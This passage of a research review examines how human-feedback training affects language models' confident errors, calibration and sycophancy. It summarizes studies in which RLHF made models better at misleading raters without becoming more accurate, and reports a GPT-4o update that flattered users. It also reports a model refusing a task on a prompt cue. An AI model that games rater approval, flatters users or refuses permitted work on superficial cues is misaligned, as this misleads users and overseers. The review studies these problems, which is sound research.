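Nearly all of these rewards require either a known right answer or a judge that can recognize one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a three-way score works poorly for long or open-ended writing. Tan and colleagues warn that a grader's mistakes can distort the confidence a model learns to state.

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, avoid the need for known answers by using the model's own confidence. The model writes ten solutions to each problem, and a program ranks them by how strongly the model favored each token of its final answer over the next most likely one. These rankings take the place of human preferences in ordinary PPO training. The table gives results on school math problems, where both starting models had already been through RLHF.

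| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B: accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B: ECE | Gemma 2 2B: accuracy | Gemma 2 2B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.7% | 0.429 | 85.6% | 0.122 |
| Further RLHF | 46.8% | 0.512 | 82.4% | 0.178 |
| Own confidence | 58.6% | 0.419 | 88.1% | 0.125 |

The model's own confidence was a better training signal than the RLHF reward model, even though neither reward explicitly penalizes a wrong answer. The source of the feedback can therefore matter too. But training on the model's own confidence hardly changed calibration on these problems, and this method cannot detect confident errors.

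The other difficulty is choosing the penalty for a wrong answer, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym, which usually does little harm, with a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. In its published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify by how much. If a developer trains for a single confidence threshold, the model will guess too often for some users and decline to answer too often for others. Training the model to state a calibrated percentage leaves the choice to the user, but Kalai and colleagues note that some users disregard low-confidence warnings.

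A penalty also works only when the grader notices the error. If the penalty is 3 points but graders award a full point to half of the wrong answers, the confidence threshold for guessing drops from 75% to 50%.

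## Whether raters can tell a true answer from a confident one

Training on human preferences can favor true answers only if raters can tell which answers are true. If they often miss errors, training favors whatever makes an answer look right. Much of the disagreement about human feedback therefore depends on how well people judge answers.

The share of a model's answers that raters approve has two parts:

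approval = (share right × approval of right answers) + (share wrong × approval of wrong answers)

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so overall approval is 60%. If the model learns enough to be right 60% of the time, approval rises to 64%. If it learns nothing but its wrong answers become convincing enough that raters approve 60% of them, approval rises to 70%. In this example, a reward based on approval increases more when the model becomes more persuasive than when it becomes more knowledgeable.

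Raters may approve a wrong answer because they can't check it, or because they could check it but like its assured or agreeable tone. A reward model trained on their ratings can then add further errors. Each of these problems needs a different remedy. For example, giving raters more time doesn't fix a reward model that predicts their ratings poorly.

### Raters who cannot check the answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers that small models gave before and after reinforcement learning with PPO. In the reading task, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Raters had ten minutes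 and could run the program on their own tests.

The 35 readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and the ten programmers were students experienced in Python. They earned more money for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how raters had checked programs in a pilot study.

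| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved: before | Wrong answers approved: after | Raters' error rate: before | Raters' error rate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

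The models' true accuracy barely changed, so almost none of the extra approval reflected more correct answers. The researchers measured approval of wrong answers only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that they were comparing the same questions.

When the reward was based on ratings of arguments, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, the figures imply that they wrongly approved an extra 10.8% of all answers and wrongly rejected an extra 4.8%. Greater trust alone would not explain the extra wrong rejections.

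Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), and the readers used their full three minutes in both cases. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the raters in every setup.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. This supports their view that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. But the models were small and are now old, and the reward in the programming task only imitated human judgment.

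In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. Crowd workers without internet access then chose between a reply that explained the mistake and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The workers usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so when they chose the false reply, it was more likely because they couldn't tell which reply was true than because they wanted their own views confirmed.

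### Raters who prefer an assured tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether tone affects how many errors people find in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors in each text. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of texts marked as containing a factual error.

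| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors in the authoritative texts about twice as often as in the cautious ones, but crowd workers found them less than a third as often in the authoritative texts as in the cautious ones. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

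The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style and knew what they were testing, so the twofold difference is a rough estimate. But the crowd workers clearly missed most of the errors, and missed the largest share in the authoritative texts.

Other crowd workers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. These scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive people found the text. Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether an assertive tone raised the scores or good texts seemed more assertive. In a related experiment, a refusal to answer lowered the overall score most, and a factual error lowered it much less.

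Another check suggests that general impressions affect judgments of fact. The researchers sometimes paired a question with the answer to a different one. Crowd workers were more likely to mark such an answer as factually wrong, although they had been told to judge its facts regardless of the question.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar bias in the data that developers use to train reward models. They searched four public sets of human and synthetic preferences for hedges such as "I'm not sure" and expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters therefore seem to have disliked hedges without particularly liking expressions of certainty.

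Preferring plain statements, though, is close to preferring confidence. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard question about capital cities, showing them only how the answer began. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers.

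The bias against hedging in the preference data is small, and part of it may be justified. Zhou and colleagues did not compare hedged and plain versions of the same answer, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts because those texts were worse in other ways.

People can also learn to use hedges well. In another version of the experiment, participants saw whole answers, decided whether to rely on each one and then learned whether they had decided correctly. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, participants came to rely on about 99% of the confident answers and 1% of the hedged ones. Raters who compare answers for a preference dataset don't normally get this feedback.

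### Raters who prefer agreement

Sharma and colleagues also took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then estimated how much each feature changed the probability that people would prefer a reply, with the other features held equal. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

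No single feature changed this probability by more than about 6 percentage points. But reinforcement learning can turn a modest majority preference into something the model does almost every time, as in the earlier example of bluffing.

A preference for agreement can also affect a widely used product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

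In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to a later statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the company's primary reward signal.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that some testers had found the model slightly "off" before its release. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. These tests also measured what users liked, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that pleased users too much. The episode is good evidence about flattery, but OpenAI's account doesn't cover whether the model also stated more false facts.

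Raters' preferences are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning, although two of the forms they measured increased during it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version sometimes did, so the behavior seems to arise during post-training. When the user named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

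It also isn't clear how often people recognize sycophancy when they reward it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and found that existing studies do not evaluate how people perceive the answers.

### Reward models that misread the ratings

Even when raters judge well, a reward model trained on their choices can favor high stated confidence, as well as features that people don't value for their own sake. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness.

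For each feature, the researchers used GPT-4o to write two versions of an answer that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four open reward models. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority on an average of 39.4% of the pairs. The paper calls this rate "miscalibration", though it doesn't measure the gap between confidence and accuracy.

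The reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. Part of the disagreement may reflect uncertainty among the judges, who were often split, especially on length.

The reward models gave the longer version a higher score in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. But in the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. They may have preferred it for some other quality that tends to accompany technical language, and the reward models may then have rewarded the jargon itself.

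Vagueness matters most for confident errors, because a vague answer contains fewer claims that a rater could find false. The reward models favored the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs. They did not exaggerate every human preference, since they favored list formatting about as often as people did and agreement with the user somewhat less often. But three commercial models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the more agreeable version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

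Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected the reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The improvement was clear only for jargon and vagueness, while disagreement rose slightly for list formatting and for agreeing with the user.

Reward models may also exaggerate people's preference against hedging. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average and hedged ones −1.86. Under the usual formula for reward models, a gap of 5.89 points implies that people would prefer the plain version more than 99% of the time, but the human data showed only a slight bias against hedging. The comparison is rough, because the openings contained no answer for the reward model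 to score.

Sharma and colleagues examined Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgments. For 95% of the misconceptions they tested, it scored a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception above a correction without an explanation. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time.

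They then instructed a model to agree with the user, had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used the reward model to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic. A perfect judge choosing from the same replies would have cut this to about 25%, so the reward model often picked a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

### Which remedies help, and on which tasks

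**Experts.** In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the researchers carefully checked summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides and found far more factual errors than crowd workers had. But relevant skill is not always enough. The programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues knew Python and could run the code, yet they still approved nearly half of the wrong programs that the model wrote after training.

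The best evidence on giving raters more time comes from the reading task, where three to five readers without a time limit had settled the correct answer to each question. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for matching these answers, it became more accurate, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than with the other rewards.

However, time alone may not be enough. The people whose ratings of arguments were used to train the reward model also had no time limit, yet training with that model raised approval of wrong answers from 41% to 65%. One possible reason is that those raters judged an argument for an answer, while the people who made the key worked out the answer themselves. The two rewards also differed in other ways, such as the number of people who judged each item, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible.

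Quotations can make an answer easier to check, but raters still have to check them. The crowd workers who missed most factual errors had been told to look facts up, and the readers who approved wrong answers had the passage in front of them. Neither experiment had a comparison group without sources, so access to sources may have helped somewhat, but it did not solve the problem.

**Labels for single claims.** Lin, Gao and colleagues reduced the number of false claims in biographies by rewarding a model according to a claim-by-claim check, but a program did the checking. The nearest human equivalent here is the list of error types that Hosking and colleagues gave to some crowd workers. Workers who marked specific errors before giving an overall score gave more weight to the errors they had found. This helps only with errors that raters notice. Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether more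 detailed feedback would keep models from learning to mislead raters.

One proposal for helping raters is debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Results on reading questions conflict. Among the studies that Wen and colleagues cite, Parrish and colleagues (2022) reported that a two-turn debate did not help people with hard questions, while Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that debate between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Other proposals have models criticize an answer or write tests for a program. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested these kinds of help on subtle, misleading errors.

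An automatic detector that reads a model's internal activations identified flawed programs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write them. It did little better than chance on the wrong programs that emerged from ordinary reward training.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each rater is without knowing the correct judgments. The method starts with a guess at the true preference for each pair of answers and scores each rater by how well their choices match these guesses. It then updates the guesses, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

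Pairs on which reliable raters disagree also count for less in training. If P is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one answer, the agreement score s and the training weight are

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

weight = ½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

The parameter λ controls how strongly the method favors agreement among raters. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote has a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote has 0.51, whereas standard DPO would treat the two votes alike.

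The method helped on general instructions, measured by how often a model's answers beat a reference model's. With Llama 3 8B and DPO, it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. With Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%, although most other comparisons improved. Huang and colleagues used only ratings of helpfulness and did not test whether the answers became more truthful.

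Methods that rely on agreement assume that raters tend to be right when they agree, which limits their use against confident errors. Suppose five raters judge a wrong answer independently and the majority decides. If each has a 41% chance of approving it, as in the reading task before training, the majority approves it 33% of the time. If each has a 65% chance, as after training, the majority approves it 76% of the time. In the second case, adding more raters makes the result worse, and a method that estimates reliability from agreement could give the least weight to the rater who noticed the error.

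## Whether the correction carries over to tasks the feedback did not cover

Even raters who judge well can rate answers on only a small share of the tasks that people give to language models. Developers can improve a model on a new task by collecting feedback on that task, but then the task is no longer really new to the model. They can also collect feedback on other tasks and hope that its effects transfer. Much of the best-known evidence for human feedback concerns the first case, which is easier.

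### Feedback on the task itself

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested an approach that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. The study covered a single task, summarizing Reddit posts, and used about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-only model ten times larger. At 6.7 billion parameters, summary length accounted for about a third of the feedback model's lead over the imitation-only model.

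Raters also scored the summaries on coverage, coherence, overall quality and accuracy. Accuracy meant how far a summary's statements appeared in the post. The feedback models scored higher than the imitation-only models on all four, particularly on coverage. The higher accuracy scores are evidence that feedback on a task can reduce invented content on that task, although raters gave a score out of seven rather than counting false claims. The researchers did not measure confidence.

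Preference and accuracy can still conflict. In one post, a bride-to-be worries that she will cry while trying on wedding dresses because her mother left when she was 14. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she never wrote. The other said only that she would cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but missed the main point. Four of seven raters preferred the inaccurate summary. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the conflict, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Their reward model was sensitive to some factual errors. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

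In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) used far less but richer feedback. InstructGPT summarized 100 Reddit posts, and a person wrote a comment on how to improve each summary. InstructGPT then wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and a program picked the revision most similar to the comment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions and tested it on 100 other posts from the same dataset.

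| Model | How often raters preferred its summary to the post author's |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19% |
| InstructGPT | 35% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first attempts | 44% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the revisions | 51% |

Each figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. In a direct comparison, raters preferred the model trained on revisions to the one trained on first attempts 57% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points, so the benefit of the written comments could be due to chance. InstructGPT had already learned from human comparisons on tens of thousands of prompts, so the 100 comments were not the only human feedback involved. The experiment measured which summaries people preferred and did not count invented details.

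Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to judge their own answers on a small set of answers graded right or wrong. They argue that models need such training before their confidence is reliable. If a model gives two wrong answers to a question, grading marks both as wrong, but a preference comparison still ranks one above the other.

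Training a model to predict grades also moves its confidence closer to the share of its answers that are right, which preference training does not do. But it requires someone who can grade answers on the new task.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues also tested transfer by having their Reddit models summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7. All the models in this table have 6.7 billion parameters.

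| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model with examples in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| Imitation of Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| Human feedback on Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| Imitation of news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| The news sites' own summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Training the model to imitate Reddit summaries made it slightly worse at summarizing news than the pretrained model, while training it with human feedback on Reddit summaries clearly helped. Raters tended to give longer summaries higher scores, and length explains between about a fifth and a half of the 0.84-point gap between feedback and imitation, depending on which model's trend is used for the adjustment.

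The overall scores are weak evidence about invented content because they closely followed coverage. The news sites' own summaries are also a poor standard of accuracy. The researchers examined 143 ratings and found 20 in which the rater scored the article's first three sentences at least 3 points above the site's summary. In ten of those 20 cases, the site's summary contained information that was not in the article. A model that imitates such summaries learns to add facts its source doesn't contain, much as Schulman feared.

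Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, also tested the shift from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and GPT-4 as the judge. The model trained with feedback wrote better summaries than the imitation-only model on both kinds of text, but its performance dropped about as much on news.

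They also tested general instructions, using models from the AlpacaFarm project. When the instructions changed mildly, the feedback and imitation models' scores against a fixed set of reference answers again fell by about the same amount, although the feedback model's lead in head-to-head comparisons grew by about 3.5 points. The feedback model held up much better than the imitation model on requests with several steps that build on one another, which is the most encouraging of their results for new tasks. However, GPT-4 judged only which answer was better, so a persuasive error could have counted as an improvement.

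When Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, the feedback model's summaries also varied much less in wording and meaning than those produced after imitation training. A third measure, which counts contradictions between sentences, showed no meaningful difference. With less variety, a wrong answer may recur in most samples and look certain to anyone who measures confidence by sampling, but Kirk and colleagues did not test this.

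A stricter penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the variety further and made the summaries worse. The simple formula for RLHF suggests the opposite, so it does not fully predict what training does.

The choice of training method also affects transfer. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (2024) introduced a preference method. In another Reddit-to-news test, the method's wins exceeded its losses by 52.9 percentage points against PPO but by only 16.5 against DPO.

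More recent work has also narrowed the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation. On a set of decision-making tasks, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traced much of imitation's poor transfer to training with a single prompt wording. When the training examples had varied prompts and included worked reasoning, imitation matched or exceeded reinforcement learning.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives a theoretical condition for this. If a type of problem has K possible answers, and the new problems require only answers that each had a probability of at least 1/log K in the training data, the error after imitation shrinks at least as fast as 1/K³. Because probabilities add up to one, at most log K of the K answers can meet this condition. So imitation can transfer well to new mixtures of answers that were common enough in training, but the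 result doesn't guarantee this for rare ones. Both papers are about solving problems correctly, which is different from recognizing when one can't.

### Reward models on unfamiliar inputs

Transfer can also fail in the reward model. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models Under Distribution Shift*, LeVine and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy and ECE separately for unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses. They treated a comparison as a classification task, in which the reward model's confidence is the probability it gives to the response it favors.

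An overconfident reward model can do more damage than a calibrated one with the same accuracy. Suppose it picks the better of two answers in 70% of comparisons on a new task but gives each choice a 90% probability of being right. Its scores for the two answers then differ by ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.20 points, whereas a probability of 70% would give a gap of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85. Reinforcement learning divides the score by β, so making the gap 2.6 times larger has the same effect as making β 2.6 times smaller.

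The summarization experiments suggest that reward models stay fairly accurate on unfamiliar prompts. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with raters on 66.5% of news comparisons, almost as often as raters agreed with one another (66.9%). Kirk and colleagues' reward model was right 75.8% of the time on Reddit and 71.6% on news, where human agreement is also lower. They also used it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the imitation-only model. The picked summaries were worse on news than on Reddit, but the drop was the same as for that model's ordinary summaries. They concluded that the loss came from the model that wrote the summaries, not from the reward model.

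Unfamiliar responses are harder to avoid, because reinforcement learning produces them. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized lightly against an early reward model, the summaries improved. With much stronger optimization, raters liked the summaries less even as the reward model scored them higher, and eventually its scores ran opposite to people's preferences. The task was summarizing Reddit posts, which the raters' feedback had covered.

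### Training on an artificial task

*Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) trains models on a task where a program can detect every hallucination, so it doesn't rely on ratings. The prompt contains a list of random names and asks, for example, for the first five that start with E. Any name that isn't on the list is a hallucination. Before training, two 13-billion-parameter chat models, Orca and Vicuna, gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time.

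The researchers generated 100,000 such examples and compared adjusting all of a model's parameters with leaving them unchanged and learning a string of numbers to add to the model's standing instructions. In both cases, they also trained the models to keep their usual answers to 50,000 ordinary prompts. They then tested the models on 1,000 web searches, 852 questions about meetings and 207 clinical reports, all with the relevant text supplied. The table gives the share of answers in which GPT-4 found unsupported content.

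| Model | Training on the name task | Web searches | Meetings | Clinical reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | None | 12.2% | 18.1% | 47.0% | 25.8% |
| Orca | Learned instruction | 10.5% | 15.8% | 28.6% | 18.3% |
| Orca | All parameters | 19.6% | 28.0% | 47.0% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna | None | 26.2% | 31.4% | 50.2% | 35.9% |
| Vicuna | Learned instruction | 24.6% | 33.3% | 42.3% | 33.4% |
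| Vicuna | All parameters | 21.1% | 29.4% | 50.5% | 33.7% |

The learned instruction reduced hallucination in five of the six cases. Most of Orca's improvement came from the clinical reports. In a separate count of medical terms and other specific items in those reports, items not mentioned in the doctor-patient conversation fell by 19%, while items that were mentioned fell by only 1%, so Orca did not improve simply by writing less.

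Training all of Orca's parameters made it worse on average, although this kind of training works at least as well on the name task. Jones and colleagues suspect that the models learned accidental features of the task. For example, correct lists of names never contain a line break, so a model may learn to avoid line breaks. It may then stop after "The items are:" when it has to write a bulleted list. Training the models to keep their usual answers to ordinary prompts counteracted some of this. Without those prompts, training all of Vicuna's parameters raised its average hallucination rate to 58.2%.

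The experiment shows that training a model to use only what the prompt contains can carry over from one narrow task to quite different ones. The training used automatic labels, though, not human feedback. A model can also learn to rely on the prompt without being able to tell what it knows from what it doesn't, and it needs that ability when the prompt supplies no text.

### A habit of checking or a list of topics

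For caution to carry over to new tasks, a model would have to learn to hedge whenever it is uncertain. It could instead learn to hedge on certain topics or phrasings, and the two can be hard to tell apart during training. Suppose a model lacks the knowledge to answer 90% of the medical questions in its training data but only 10% of the geography questions. Hedging on every medical question and no geography question would then be right 90% of the time. If the model later gets 100 legal questions and lacks the knowledge to answer 70 of them, it will hedge on those 70 if it learned to hedge when uncertain, but on none if it learned the topic rule.

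Some earlier experiments suggest that models learn a general habit of declining, at least across similar tasks. Kang and colleagues' model declined more often as questions became less familiar, and a Qwen model that Wei and colleagues trained on one set of factual questions also declined to answer about half the questions in another set. InstructGPT's hedged answer about whether a cannonball would break a pumpkin looks more like a learned style. Training one model to imitate expressions of confidence made it worse at ranking its answers on unfamiliar datasets, so training a model to express uncertainty can reduce how well its confidence transfers.

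*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets, which included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Further training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it by 24% on average, even in math and science, the subjects that such training covers. If this training had strengthened a general habit of checking, models should have become better at declining to answer, especially in those subjects. The decline is consistent with rewards that give no credit for declining to answer, but it concerns reasoning training rather than human feedback, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

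An unanswerable question also differs from one that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. To decline a question with a false premise, the model has to detect the flaw, which can require knowledge rather than uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but often fail to decline when it can't. This suggests that they don't reliably act on information they already have.

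### Whether models act on what they know about themselves

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) examined this gap in 16 chat models from eight developers. The benchmark first measures each model's accuracy on 5,000 questions in eight subject areas. One experiment then gave 11 of the models about 150 tasks each. Every task required a skill from one of these areas without naming it. A model whose self-knowledge carries over should be less confident when the unnamed skill is one of its weak ones.

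Wang measured this with the average absolute correlation between accuracy in the hidden area and confidence on the task. The results for the 11 models ranged from 0.019 to 0.175. Because the measure ignores the correlation's sign, random confidence would score about 0.065 with 150 tasks, and four of the models scored at about that level or below. The other seven showed a weak relationship, possibly in the wrong direction. But the measure uses a model's average accuracy in an area, so it penalizes a model for being rightly confident about an easy question in a weak area.

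The models were also overconfident on tasks that combined skills. On 112 tasks that each required two of the eight areas, every model's average confidence was above 73%, while its accuracy was below 54%. Many new tasks are new mainly because they combine familiar skills, so this result may apply widely.

In another experiment, the models worked through 597 tasks. For each, they could answer, use a tool or pass the question on. Wang counted how often they chose to answer in their weak areas and were wrong.

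| What the model received | Wrong answers given without help, in weak areas |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 60.0% |
| Its own accuracy scores | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction on how to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program that enforced limits based on the scores | 14.3% |

Telling the models where they were weak made no difference by itself, which suggests that they don't generally use such information on their own. Instructing them to use the scores helped somewhat, so they have some ability to apply them. The program restricted the models in the same areas where Wang counted the errors, which makes the result in the last row less surprising. The model would not have failed on about 39% of the questions that the program passed to helpers. When the helpers were right only half the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%.

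Wang did not train any models or compare them with their base versions, so *MIRROR* can't show how human feedback affected them. The transfer experiment included no proprietary frontier model, and some ranges in the paper's text do not match its main table. Wang also cites a 2025 paper by Schmied and colleagues in which reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between models' knowledge and their actions, so training may work even though supplying the scores in a prompt did not.

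### Confidence on an unusual task

In an October 2026 study, Lee asked models to match exam answers to their writers' ages. This test is small but more current, covering 1,081 sessions, and the table combines four versions of the task. A correlation of 1 would mean that confidence perfectly tracked whether an answer was right, and a correlation of 0 would mean that confidence carried no information about it.

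| Model | Answers | Average confidence | Typical spread of confidence | Correlation with being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 324 | 68% | 7 points | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 201 | 88% | 6 points | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 309 | 62% | 13 points | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 393 | 73% | 8 points | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 396 | 85% | 8 points | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 396 | 88% | 5 points | 0.02 |

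Only Claude Fable 5 had a statistically significant positive correlation, and it was weak. Each model mostly stated its own usual level of confidence, whatever the answer. When the answers came without any background, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones, although its average stated confidence (64%) was close to its accuracy (63%).

With only three texts, a negative correlation may mean little more than that a model was most confident about a text it usually misjudged. The three matches in a session also depend on one another, so the results look more certain than they are. GPT-4o was no longer a frontier model by 2026, so four of the five models behind the finding that confidence was uninformative were current.

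GPT-5.6 Sol was much less overconfident than GPT-4o. It also refused to match the texts in 15 sessions, whereas GPT-4o never refused. It sometimes explained that nobody can reliably infer a writer's age or gender from an anonymous sample. That reason applies to every version of the task, yet 12 of the 15 refusals came when the prompt mentioned that the answers were from a community-college biology final. The model was not significantly less accurate with that prompt, so its caution here seems to have depended more on a cue in the prompt than on how likely it was to be wrong.

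## How often current models still state falsehoods with confidence

Most of the experiments described so far used small models or changed one training step at a time. Commercial models have had all these kinds of training, and their published hallucination rates in 2026 range from 4% to 94%. The models differ widely, but the rates are also easy to misread because researchers divide the number of false answers by different totals.

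### What the percentage is a percentage of

Many of the 2026 figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes the original version as 6,000 questions in six broad fields, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, gives this definition:

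hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out the questions a model answered correctly and measures how often the model answered the rest wrongly instead of declining.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5's accuracy as 57%, and a June blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), gave its hallucination rate as 86%. At those rates, out of 1,000 questions, GPT-5.5 would fail to answer 430 correctly and would give false answers to about 370 of those. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the 4.2% rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the lowest of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right. A model with that rate and exactly 45% accuracy would give about 23 false answers per 1,000 questions. The table shows how the percentages change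 with the denominator, ignoring partly right answers.

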